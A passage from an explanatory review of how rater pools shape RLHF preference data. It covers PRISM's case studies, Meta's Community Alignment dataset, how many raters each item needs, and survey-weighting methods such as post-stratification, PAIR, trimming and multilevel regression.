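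The regional results need caution because the same case study found small samples unreliable. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 raters at random, the top ten models' scores were too close and too variable to rank the models clearly. A sample of that size provides only about 14 contests for each pair of models. PRISM has just 60 raters born in Asia, so a seven-place fall there could easily be partly due to chance. The African group has 118 members, but 91 of them were born in South Africa, so it represents the continent poorly.

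Kirk and colleagues also compared their ranking with one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers. OpenAI's GPT models did noticeably worse in PRISM, and some open models did better. Differences between the raters may partly explain this, but the conversations differed too. Chatbot Arena's users brought more coding and other practical tasks, whereas the PRISM researchers had asked participants for controversial conversations. A refusal lowered a reply's score in PRISM by about nine points, other measured features being equal, and a cautious model is likely to refuse more often when asked about abortion than about spreadsheets.

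### Who is satisfied with the model a sample chooses

The third case study bears most directly on whether a pool of raters can stand for a population. It asks what happens to people outside the sample when the sample decides. The ideal experiment would train a separate model on each group's feedback. That was beyond the scope of the study, so Kirk and colleagues let samples of raters choose among the 21 existing models. They ran the following procedure on the US raters and repeated it for the UK:

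1. Draw a deciding group at random. In four versions it has 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole national sample. In three others it has 100 people who are all men, all white, or all aged 45 or over.
2. Average each person's scores for each model, then average these figures across the deciding group. The model with the highest result wins.
3. Calculate how highly a wider population rates the winner. This is either the whole national sample or one part of it: everyone who is not male, everyone who is not white, or everyone under 45.
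4. Repeat with new draws to see how the results vary for each kind of deciding group.

For a population $p$ and a model $i$, the satisfaction measured in the third step is

$$\mathrm{MeanRating}(p,i)=\frac{1}{|p'|}\sum_{j\in p'}\mathrm{Rating}(j,i)$$

where $\mathrm{Rating}(j,i)$ is person $j$'s own average score for the model's opening replies, and $p'$ contains the members of $p$ who saw that model. Averaging within each person first gives everyone one vote on a model, however often they met it. This has the same effect as the weight $1/n_i$.

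Small deciding groups were more likely than larger ones to choose a model that the population rated poorly. For any target level of satisfaction, a larger group seemed at least as likely to reach it. When only American men decided, the US sample as a whole did worse than when 100 people from the full sample decided. People left out of a restricted sample tended to be less satisfied.

More surprisingly, the US sample as a whole rated the models chosen by a group of 100 white Americans higher than those chosen by 100 people drawn from everyone, yet the white group's choices left people who were not white worse off. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose white people make up 70% of a population and rate model A at 60 and model B at 58, while everyone else rates A at 40 and B at 44. The overall averages are 54.0 for A and 53.8 for B. An all-white group sees a two-point lead and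 will usually choose A, while a mixed group sees almost no difference and will choose B nearly as often. The all-white group's choices therefore score slightly higher on the overall average, but the minority more often gets a model it rates four points lower.

A developer who checks only average satisfaction could thus conclude that an all-white pool works better than a representative one. To notice the harm, the developer would have to know which ratings came from the minority and report them separately.

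Kirk and colleagues also measured how often people gave a model the top score when it appeared among the opening replies. The most popular model in the US reached 45%, well above the 25% expected if people chose at random among four replies, but most people still preferred one of the alternatives. Better sampling can help find the single model that suits a population best, but it cannot remove the disagreement within that population.

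The general pattern also held in the UK, when top choices replaced average scores, and when the researchers filled in missing ratings with estimates. The subgroups were small, however, so some differences may be noise. Groups may have chosen differently because they had different tastes or because they talked about different things, and the experiment cannot separate the two. When the deciding group is drawn from the same people who judge the outcome, some ratings count twice. This probably makes large samples look better than they would if new people judged the outcome. Choosing an existing model also gives much less precise control than training one, so the effects may not be the same size in RLHF.

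### What quotas on an online platform cannot fix

A quota controls how many people come from each group, but not which people. Suppose half of a country's women aged 25 to 34 are religious, but only a third of those on the recruitment platform are. Filling the quota gives the right number of young women but too few religious ones. A sample ten times larger would have the same bias, with less random error.

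*Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* gives direct evidence of this problem on Prolific. It compares results from the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, run in 2024 on a nationally representative sample and on a second sample from Prolific. The Prolific sample was close to census figures on age and sex, and roughly right on ethnicity and region, but its members were more educated and more liberal, and had more experience with AI. They also expressed less moral concern for AI. PRISM probably has a similar bias. About 84% of its raters had already used a language model, either directly or inside another product, and the study required a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded anyone who goes online only by phone.

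Kirk and colleagues narrowed the pool further by recruiting only people fluent in English, and about 99% of the text is in English. This requirement excludes some immigrants in the US and most of the population in Mexico or Chile. The Mexicans and Chileans who remain are likely to be better educated and more exposed to American culture than their compatriots, so the dataset may understate how much countries differ.

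Pay affects who takes part and how they behave. Raters earned £9 an hour wherever they lived, and the task took about 70 minutes. That rate attracts different kinds of people in Switzerland and South Africa, and few people with well-paid work will accept it in either country. Kirk and colleagues add that someone paid to finish a task may not judge as a real user would. For example, a rater might give the top score to an offensive model because it is more fun to talk to.

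Small subgroups remain a problem even with perfect recruitment. A random sample of 300 people can measure an evenly split opinion to within about six percentage points, with 95% confidence. A minority that is 12% of the population would have about 36 members in that sample, and the margin of error for them would be about 16 points. PRISM contains five Hindus and four Sikhs. Survey weights could give these nine people more influence, but could not show what other Hindus and Sikhs think.

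### The case for a documented sample

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps and say their dataset is still subject to the "tyranny of the (English-speaking) crowdworker". The best defence of PRISM is that anyone can inspect its faults. They can count the missing groups, leave out the large UK and US samples, or give some raters more weight and see what changes. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with the InstructGPT data. A sample is also less likely to mislead when its makers describe it as biased than when it passes for generic human opinion.

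Later research supports this defence, because much of it depends on the profiles. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compares models trained on PRISM's full pool, on its US-representative subset and on data shaped by sortition, the selection of a panel by lot under demographic constraints. It notes that public preference datasets rarely include such detailed information about raters. *PRISM-X* (2026) makes a similar point and uses PRISM to adapt models to individual users, a natural response to the finding that no single model satisfied a majority. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses the dataset to measure whose opinions reward models match, and finds statistically significant differences between the models.

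Documentation helps only if later users take account of it. *PRISM-X* describes the UK and US groups as census-representative samples of 300 people. Kirk and colleagues ordered samples of that size, but the ones they received were larger and matched the census less well than "census-representative" suggests. They also advise treating two scores as tied if they differ by less than about five to ten points, partly because people do not use a slider with perfect consistency, but in the sortition experiments any difference counts as a preference.

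Publishing profiles also puts the raters' privacy at risk. Their conversations cover abortion, religion, workplace disputes and intimate relationships, and Kirk and colleagues warn that someone might identify them despite the pseudonyms. A company with millions of judgements could reasonably hesitate to release the same detail, though it could publish summary figures for its rater pool at much less risk.

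PRISM also gave its raters no power over any model in use. Kirk and colleagues call the raters' participation "thin" for this reason, and because raters do not normally share in the profits from the models they improve. In Coyne's terms, the ratings are evidence about what people like, and developers can ignore them.

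## National samples and varied answers: Meta's Community Alignment dataset

Kirk and colleagues recruited a varied group of raters for PRISM, but those raters could choose only among answers from 21 existing models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such answers differ enough for raters to show what they value.

The researchers, most of them at Meta, worked with two separate groups. For a survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country's population on age, gender, education and region, and the US sample also matched on race. A data-labelling company then recruited 3,603 raters in the same five countries for Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. The evidence about national populations comes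 from the survey, because the dataset's raters resemble their countries much less closely.

### What 15,000 people chose

The survey used 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "Who were the Normans?". Each person saw a random 20 and picked the best of four short answers to each. The researchers had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model write several answers that reflected contrasting values, then selected three by hand, one from each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth was Llama's default answer.

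About 70% of the requests concerned two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasize reason and individual autonomy. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security and are associated with low trust, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, environmental protection and a say in decisions. In a pilot study with about 200 people per country, these two dimensions had separated people's preferences most clearly.

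A secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5, and a traditional or survival answer 0. A person's score on a dimension was the average of their answers' scores. Someone who chose two secular-rational answers, one balanced and one traditional would score 0.625.

In every country the scores centred on "balanced", with many people in each of the four quadrants formed by the two dimensions. Scores were similar across the five countries, even though the same dimensions explain large differences between countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that requests for travel tips or writing help do not bring out those differences. If so, recruiting more widely within the countries already in a rater pool may add more variety on everyday requests than adding another country.

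The researchers then put the same requests to 21 models, 20 times each. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one that people had seen, and the researchers scored the results on the same scale. In English, nearly all the models fell in the quadrant for secular-rational and self-expression values. They leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, when asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, a small Llama model gave an answer that emphasised civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access and saving time in Hindi.

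### How the researchers computed the 41% match

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers matched only 41% of human preference scores. They took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. With $s_i$ and $e_i$ for person $i$'s scores on the secular-rational and self-expression scales, and $n$ for the number of people, the figure is

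$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : s_i\ge s_{\min}\ \text{and}\ e_i\ge e_{\min}\,\}$$

If the lowest model scores were 0.55 and 0.60, a person with scores of 0.70 and 0.65 would count as matched, but a person with 0.90 and 0.50 would not. The 41% therefore doesn't measure how many people the models satisfy. A person who scores 1 on both scales counts as matched even if every model scores near 0.6, and one unusual model could raise the figure even if the other twenty stayed the same.

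The researchers also left out every choice of Llama's default answer. People picked the default more often than the 25% expected by chance: 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The researchers excluded these choices because they reasoned that the default usually sat at the secular-rational or self-expression end, which gave that end two of the four answers. But the exclusion discards much of the evidence that people like what models already write. When the researchers put these choices back, scores shifted towards self-expression, though many people in each country still scored on the survival side. The spread between traditional and secular-rational stayed balanced.

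Leaving out the default also makes each person's score less reliable. An American saw about 14 requests on the two dimensions and, at the average rate, chose the default for eight or nine of them. That leaves about three choices per dimension if the requests were evenly divided. Someone who makes three random picks among the other three answers has a 37% chance of scoring one-third or less, and the same chance of scoring two-thirds or more. Random choices would therefore also spread people's scores widely. If the lowest model scores were 0.5, random choices would put about 40% of people in the region that counts as a match.

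Some of the variation is probably real, since people in the pilot study also wanted different things when they wrote their own ideal answers. A better test would check whether people's scores on half of their requests predict their scores on the other half.

### Preferences that no answer offers

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the consequence for training with a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one about how healing takes time. If all the candidate answers are secular, a religious rater can only choose the warmest or the clearest, so the comparison records a preference for warmth or clarity but no information about faith.

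The Bradley–Terry model shows why rater weights cannot solve this. Let an answer's score be $r(y)=a\,v(y)+q(y)$, where $v$ is how spiritual the answer is, $a$ is how much raters value that, and $q$ covers everything else. The model learns from differences between scores:

$$r(y_1)-r(y_2)=a\,\big(v(y_1)-v(y_2)\big)+q(y_1)-q(y_2)$$

When two answers are equally secular, $v(y_1)=v(y_2)$ and $a$ drops out of the comparison. The religious rater's judgement is then only about $q$, and giving it ten times the weight doesn't change that. A perfectly representative sample of the country would have the same problem.

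Developers usually draw the candidates independently, by running the same prompt through a model several times with some randomness in the choice of words. Averaged across models, 15% of sets of four answers drawn this way contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained at least one survival answer. Changing the amount of randomness did not reliably make the values in the answers more varied. If each answer had a 4% chance of being traditional, about 15% of sets of four would contain a traditional answer, and a rater would need to read 23 independent answers to have a 60% chance of finding one.

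Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with four answers by prompting a model to write all four together and make them "represent diverse values". Coverage of survival values rose from 30% to 53%. They call the method negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. When GPT-4o answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times independently, every answer began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four answers together, one defended taking a break, another offered to talk through the task, and a third suggested starting with just five minutes of work.

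The instruction did not mention tradition or survival, so the models could evidently write answers reflecting those values but rarely did so by default. Even so, 40% of the sets of answers written together had no traditional answer.

### Training on PRISM's prompts

To see whether more varied candidate answers change what a model learns, the researchers built three training datasets from the opening prompts in PRISM. The first had four independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B to each prompt, the second had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third had four answers that Llama wrote together. A GPT-4o judge, rather than the PRISM raters, picked the answer that best expressed one chosen value, as if every rater held that value. The researchers trained two Llama models on these choices by several methods, and the judge then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's.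 A win rate of 50% for the trained model means training had not moved it towards the value.

The table gives the win rates of the larger Llama model after direct preference optimization.

| Value the judge favoured | Independent answers, one model | PRISM's original answers, 21 models | Answers written together, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
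| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

Answers from 21 models did little better than answers from one, because the models favour similar values. Contrasting answers helped with all four values, including the two that the models already favoured, because a judge who likes self-expression can show that preference only when another answer offers less of it.

PRISM's original answers produced win rates of 60% or more in several tests, so Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe this as a failure of standard methods to learn varied preferences from ordinary candidates. The contrasting answers did not always do better. When the researchers showed the smaller model ten example choices without retraining it, its win rate for survival values was 43% with the contrasting answers and 49% with PRISM's. In the reinforcement-learning runs,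 they often set a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model when using independent answers, to prevent the model from collapsing into refusals. The stronger penalty would have lowered the win rates for those answers, but it does not affect the results in the table.

The same judge chose the training answers and marked the results. On 120 comparisons labelled by hand, it matched the researchers' labels 86% of the time on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension. Zhang and colleagues argue that its errors matter little because they were testing whether a model can learn the judge's preferences, whatever these are. This is a fair defence of the finding that similar candidates do not reveal preferences. But we don't know whether religious or security-minded people would prefer the retrained models, because none of them rated the results.

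The researchers also admit that their case for the remedy is weaker than their case against ordinary sampling. They tested only two dimensions of value, and would have liked to show that contrasting answers reveal many other kinds of preference. They chose the survey's dimensions, requests and final wording of the answers themselves, and people may have picked an answer for its tone. A model asked for "diverse values" may produce a caricature of a traditional answer that traditional people dislike. Contrasting answers could also be less useful in training if they differ too much from what the model normally writes.

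### The raters of the released dataset

Community Alignment applies the remedy. In the first turn of each conversation, raters chose among three contrasting answers and a default one, all from Llama 3.3 70B. In later turns, all four answers were contrasting. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

The instructions told raters to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. The researchers checked for carelessness with sets in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt. Raters of any political or religious outlook can pass such a test, unlike OpenAI's tests, which measured agreement with its researchers. Auditors also graded the reasons raters wrote for their choices, and the project removed more than 350 people who failed these or other checks. But raters had to write their reasons in English, which may have favoured educated people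 in Brazil or Italy.

Meta originally wanted raters who resembled each country's users of generative AI in age, gender and education, and whose ethnic mix followed the census or the best available substitute. The raters it recruited were far from matching this target population, which also differed from the survey's. In India, 69% of the raters were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff had to help them by video call.

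After a second round of recruitment, the researchers used an algorithm designed for selecting citizens' assemblies to pick subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. The subsets contain 2,215 of the 3,603 raters. Most groups' shares are within five percentage points of the target, though the gap is larger for people over 55 in France and Italy.

The researchers could not balance the subsets by education, and they warn against treating them as fully representative. In the balanced American subset of 350 people, about 77% had completed a post-secondary qualification or done graduate study. About 34% called themselves left-leaning and 15% right-leaning. In the full American group the figures were 33% and 17%, so balancing the other characteristics did not correct the political tilt.

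Raters' influence also varies more in this dataset than in PRISM. The median rater completed 26 conversations and the most active one completed 249. At four comparisons per conversation, that person would still account for less than half a percent of all comparisons. The dataset keeps each person's judgements separate, so a developer can weight them to give every rater equal influence.

### How many raters each item needs

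In PRISM, each conversation had a single rater. If one person prefers a religious answer to one prompt and another prefers a secular answer to a different prompt, nobody can tell whether the people or the prompts explain the difference. Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, so researchers can observe disagreement directly. These prompts come from a list written in advance, and the instructions for generating it excluded politics, human rights and mental health. Raters could bring up politics in their own prompts, but normally only the rater who wrote a prompt judged the answers to it.

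Ten raters give only a rough picture of a divided public. When people split evenly on a question, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points with ten raters and 10 points with 100.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, studied how to divide a fixed budget between items and raters per item when testing a model by comparing its labels with people's. They simulated ratings based on existing datasets in which several people had labelled each item, and varied the number of raters per item from one to several hundred. In the simulations, model A gives labels in the same proportions as human raters and model B does the same with some errors added, so a good test should show that A is better.

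The best number of raters per item depended on what the test measured. The table shows the smallest budget that reliably separated the two models at one level of error, and the best number of raters per item within that budget. "Majority label" means checking whether the model gives the most common human label. "All opinions" means comparing the model's whole distribution of labels with the raters'.

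| Items | Majority label: total ratings | Majority label: raters per item | All opinions: total ratings | All opinions: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job-related tweets, 5 possible labels | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job-related tweets, 12 possible labels | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

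In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for general readers, Korn and Welty (2026) say that most researchers use one to five raters per item, but that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. The larger numbers in the table are the most efficient settings in the simulations, so fewer raters might also have been enough. These settings also leave room for very few items. A budget of 500 ratings with 80 raters per item covers six conversations, and the last row describes 240 people judging a single tweet. Such a test could tell the two simulated models apart, but a developer would learn almost nothing about other subjects. Pandita and colleagues, who judged settings by the width of the confidence interval instead, got the best results for the full range of opinion with ten raters or fewer.

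Other work by members of the group suggests that more raters per item are needed. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that even with 1,000 items, a measure of the average gap between model and human ratings needed at least 25 raters per item. The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* treated each rating as independent, although in practice one strict rater may judge hundreds of items strictly. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounted for such habits. On a similar measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for chatbot safety and from 9 to 20 for toxic comments.

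None of these studies trained a model on preference data, and *Forest vs Tree* did not check its results on newly collected ratings, for lack of budget, so its figures are a rough guide for RLHF. The difference between the two kinds of measurement probably applies to RLHF too. One rater on each of many prompts is a sensible use of money when each question has one right answer, but a developer who wants to know how divided the public is needs dozens of raters on the same prompt.

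If 100 raters had judged each prompt, Community Alignment's 233,319 comparisons would have covered about 2,300 prompts. That is enough for a broad list of contested subjects, but it would have left no comparisons for the prompts raters wrote themselves.

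## Correcting an unrepresentative pool with survey weights

Community Alignment had more than 3,600 raters, yet 69% of those in India were men. Polling companies have the same problem with most surveys, because the people who respond rarely match the public. They usually correct for this by counting some people's answers more than others', rather than by recruiting again. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to the labels people supply for training language models.

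### Population share divided by sample share

PAIR (Population-Aligned Instance Replication) starts with post-stratification, a standard technique in survey research. After collecting the answers, the researcher sorts people into groups, or strata, and gives everyone in group $s$ the weight

$$w_s=\frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

where $P_s$ is the group's share of the target population and $S_s$ is its share of the sample. Members of an over-represented group get a weight below 1 and members of an under-represented group get a weight above 1. Each group's share of the total weight then equals its share of the population.

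Eckman and colleagues work through an example with two equally common types of people, in which type A people are less likely than type B people to find a tweet offensive. If two-thirds of the raters are type A and one-third are type B, the weights are 0.75 for A and 1.5 for B. Only the ratio matters, so the researchers rescale the weights to 1 and 2 and duplicate every type B label in the training data.

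Two copies of a label add the same amount to the training loss as one label with a weight of 2. But copying requires rounding, so a group with a weight of 1.4 would get no extra copies. A developer can avoid this by multiplying each label's loss by its exact weight, which the researchers mention as an alternative.

The weights depend on whom the raters are meant to represent. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of Americans who use AI assistants, weighted its respondents to match AI users rather than all adults, because AI use rises with education and falls with age. Suppose people over 60 are 30% of a country's adults, 15% of its AI users and 10% of a rater pool. Each rater over 60 gets a weight of 3 if the model should reflect the country's adults, but 1.5 if it should reflect AI users. A developer might also give a minority more weight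 than its population share to protect it.

Weighting also requires choosing the characteristics that define the groups. Eckman and colleagues recommend characteristics that affect both who becomes a rater and how people judge. *PLURAL* (2026), which describes a dataset of simulated preferences, used a similar test to choose a representative subset of people from an international values survey. The paper calculated how much of the variation in answers each characteristic explained, and chose sex, four age bands and three levels of education.

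Those three characteristics produce 24 combinations. A pool of 100 raters would average about four people per combination, and some combinations would probably be empty. Post-stratification also requires the population share of every combination, which official statistics may not provide. *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), a guide to Meta's software for weighting surveys, describes a common alternative called raking. Raking adjusts the weights to match the population on sex, then on age, then on education, and repeats the cycle until the weights barely change. The weighted pool then has about the right shares of women and of people over 60, but it may still have too few women over 60.

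### A simulation with 3,000 tweets

Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on 3,000 English-language tweets. Fifteen people had labelled each tweet as offensive or not, and as hate speech or not, and the researchers used 12 of those labels. They then simulated new raters of two types. If a share $p$ of the original raters had called a tweet offensive, a type A rater did so with probability $p-d$ and a type B rater with probability $p+d$, with both probabilities kept between 0 and 1. The researchers tried values of $d$ from 5 to 30 percentage points.

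For each value, they built four training datasets:

| Dataset | Labels from type A per tweet | Labels from type B per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| Corrected with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each dataset to classify tweets, and tested it on unseen tweets. One measure was calibration error, the average gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet is offensive and the share $p$ of the original raters who called it offensive. The other was F1, a score for yes-or-no decisions that penalises both false alarms and missed cases.

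With the unbalanced datasets, calibration error for offensive language grew as $d$ increased. With the corrected dataset, it stayed close to the representative dataset's level. F1 was much the same for all four datasets. For tweets away from the limits, the expected average label is $p-d/3$ in the smaller unbalanced dataset and $p-d/2$ in the larger one. If $p$ is 80% and $d$ is 20 points, these averages are about 73% and 70%. The model therefore learns the wrong probability, which raises calibration error, but a classifier that flags every tweet above 50% makes the same decision, so F1 barely changes.

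For hate speech, the results were unstable and PAIR brought no clear gain. When $d$ was between 10 and 20 points, the model trained on representative data had the worst calibration of the four. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the design of the simulation and the rarity of the label, which raters applied in only about 17% of cases.

The design could produce this result without any fault in the weighting. Suppose none of the original raters considered a tweet hateful, and let $d$ be 20 points. Type A raters still never call it hateful, because a probability cannot fall below zero, but type B raters do so 20% of the time. The expected share of hateful labels is then 10% in the representative dataset and about 7% or 5% in the unbalanced ones. Since the test still uses 0% as the correct value, the representative dataset has the largest expected error.

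The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with only the ambiguous tweets, on which 40% to 60% of the original raters had said yes. The limits do not affect these tweets. On the 267 ambiguous for offensive language, PAIR again restored calibration and left F1 about the same. On the 360 ambiguous for hate speech, the corrected and representative datasets seemed to do better than the unbalanced ones on both measures. These sets are small, and the researchers generated each dataset only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

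In this simulation, the raters also differed only by type, and the researchers knew every rater's type and each type's share of the population. No real developer has that advantage. The researchers tested PAIR on classifiers, and did not train a reward model or use RLHF.

Calibration still matters for reward models because they turn shares of choices into scores. If an unbalanced pool lowers an answer's share of choices from 50% to 43%, its score relative to the alternative falls by about 0.28. With a penalty of 0.1 for moving away from the starting model, that drop divides the trained model's odds of giving that answer rather than the alternative by about 17.

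### Weighting preference data

The nearest test on preference data is *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, by three researchers at Cornell University. They trained Llama models on comparisons derived from PRISM's ratings, using DPO without a separate reward model. Their target population was American adults, described by ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age.

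The researchers did not use post-stratification. Their software constructed a lottery over possible panels of 145 raters, each of which roughly matched the US on all seven characteristics. The lottery also made the smallest chance of selection as large as possible. If $\pi_i$ is rater $i$'s chance of selection and $n_i$ is the number of comparisons that rater made, each comparison gets the weight

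$$\frac{\pi_i}{n_i}$$

Dividing by $n_i$ gives raters equal votes, and multiplying by $\pi_i$ adjusts for the make-up of the pool. A developer could combine equal votes with post-stratification by replacing $\pi_i$ with $P_s/S_s$.

For comparison, one model was trained on all 1,394 raters without weights and another on a single panel drawn from the lottery. The test used 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. For the largest Llama model, with eight billion parameters, the weighted version beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%), and the single-panel version beat it 61.8% of the time.

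Weighting therefore helped only slightly, and the demographic correction may not explain the gain. The unweighted model gave more influence to raters who submitted more judgements, while the weighted model gave all raters equal influence and then adjusted for demographics. Separating the two effects would require a model trained with equal influence per rater and no demographic adjustment.

In the abstract, the researchers interpret the panel's larger lead as evidence for making the sample representative when collecting preferences instead of correcting it afterwards. But they drew the panel from data that Kirk and colleagues had already collected. They also prove that the panel's training loss, averaged over every panel the lottery could produce, equals the weighted loss, so better demographic balance is unlikely to explain a ten-point difference.

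The result may depend on who happened to be on this panel. Repetition may also have helped, since the panel supplied about a tenth of the comparisons and the model went through them about 20 times rather than twice. When the researchers shortened the panel model's training to test this, the order of the models stayed the same. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the US.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* reports good results from weighting human preference data for reward models, but its weights do not correct for the make-up of the rater pool. The paper does not test whether survey weights would make a reward model more representative.

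### What large weights cost

Suppose a group makes up 20% of a population but supplies only 2 of 100 raters. Post-stratification gives those two people a weight of 10 each and everyone else about 0.82. Each of the two then has a tenth of the total weight, so one person's mistakes or unusual taste can noticeably change the result.

Survey researchers express this cost as an effective sample size, using a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish:

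$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If all the weights are equal, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of people. In the example, the weights add up to 100 and their squares to about 265, so the effective sample size is $100^2/265$, or about 38. The weighted pool of 100 gives estimates about as precise as an unweighted random sample of 38. PAIR's example loses much less precision. Its nine labels, six with a weight of 1 and three with a weight of 2, are equivalent to eight equally weighted labels.

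Sarig and colleagues demonstrate the trade-off with simulated data on the happiness of 1,000 respondents. The true population average was 56.3, but the unweighted sample averaged 48.6. Weighting by age, gender and income raised the estimate to 53.4, which removed more than half of the error, but it also reduced the effective sample size to 527. In this case, the smaller error was well worth the loss of precision. Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to people's answers, so it only roughly estimates the loss for any particular question.

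The formula also applies when every rater gets an equal vote. In the earlier example, one rater made 200 comparisons and twenty others made 10 each. With $w_i=1/n_i$, the 400 weights sum to 21 and their squares sum to 2.005, so the effective number of comparisons is $21^2/2.005$, or about 220. Giving raters equal votes therefore seems to discard almost half of the data.

However, 200 comparisons from one person are not 200 independent pieces of evidence about what people want. The formula gives a very different result when applied to each rater's total influence. The unweighted pool is equivalent to fewer than four equally influential people, because the prolific rater dominates it. Giving each rater an equal vote raises that number to 21. The drawback of equal votes therefore matters for questions of fact, but much less when raters stand for a community.

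### Capping weights and borrowing from similar people

Trimming caps the largest weights so that the results depend less on a few people, but the developer has to accept that the pool will remain somewhat unrepresentative. The software that Sarig and colleagues describe caps large weights automatically and rescales the rest to keep the total unchanged.

The table shows the results of applying different caps to the pool of 100. We assume that 60% of the majority and 30% of the minority prefer answer A, so the correct figure for the population is 54%. Typical error combines the remaining bias with random variation in who is in the pool.

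| Weight of each minority rater | Minority's share of influence | Effective sample size | Average estimate for A | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 2% | 100 | 59.4% | 7.3 |
| 3 | 6% | 92 | 58.2% | 6.6 |
| 5 | 10% | 75 | 57.0% | 6.3 |
| 10 (full correction) | 20% | 38 | 54.0% | 7.6 |

The full correction is right on average across pools, but its typical error in a single pool is slightly larger than with no correction. A cap of 5 gives the smallest error. If the two groups disagreed more, with 70% of the majority and 20% of the minority preferring A, the full correction would have the smallest error of the four. A developer with only two minority raters cannot tell from their answers how large the disagreement is.

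*Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (Barratt, Angeris and Boyd, 2020) treats the problem as a search for weights that make the sample match the population well while staying close to equal. A developer can require every weight to lie between $1/\kappa$ and $\kappa$ times the average, where $\kappa$ is the chosen limit, and can accept a range, such as 45% to 55% women, instead of an exact figure. A strict limit may make the target impossible to reach, because it reduces the influence of the groups that the pool underrepresents. If $\kappa$ is 2, for example, the two minority raters can never have more than 4% of the influence between them.

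Multilevel regression with post-stratification tries to get more information out of small groups. It first fits a statistical model that predicts how people with each combination of characteristics would answer. It then averages these predictions, using each combination's share of the population. In a simplified version, the estimate for combination $c$ is

$$\hat\theta_c=\lambda_c\,\bar y_c+(1-\lambda_c)\,m_c,\qquad \lambda_c=\frac{n_c}{n_c+\sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

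where $\bar y_c$ is the average answer of the $n_c$ raters in that combination, and $m_c$ is the model's prediction from people who share some of their characteristics. The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much people within a combination differ, and $\tau^2$ measures how far combinations typically depart from the model's predictions. The estimate for the whole population is $\sum_c P_c\,\hat\theta_c$.

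Suppose both minority raters chose answer A, while the model predicts that 50% of people like them would. With plausible values of 0.25 for $\sigma^2$ and 0.04 for $\tau^2$, $\lambda_c$ is about 0.24 and the estimate is 62%, compared with 100% from the two answers alone. If 50 minority raters had all chosen A, $\lambda_c$ would be 0.89 and the estimate 94%. The more raters a group has, the more its estimate depends on their own answers rather than on those of similar people.

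This method gives steadier estimates than post-stratification and can make a prediction even for a combination with no raters. But it makes a small group with distinctive views look more like everyone else than it is. Applying it to RLHF would also take an extra step, because it estimates the share of people who prefer an answer and does not produce a simple weight for each rater. One option would be to train the reward model on the estimated share of the population that prefers each answer in a pair.

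### Whether raters resemble the rest of their group

All these methods assume that the raters from each group judge much as the group's members who are not in the pool would. If the two minority raters joined because they are unusually enthusiastic about AI, a weight of 10 multiplies the influence of that enthusiasm by ten.

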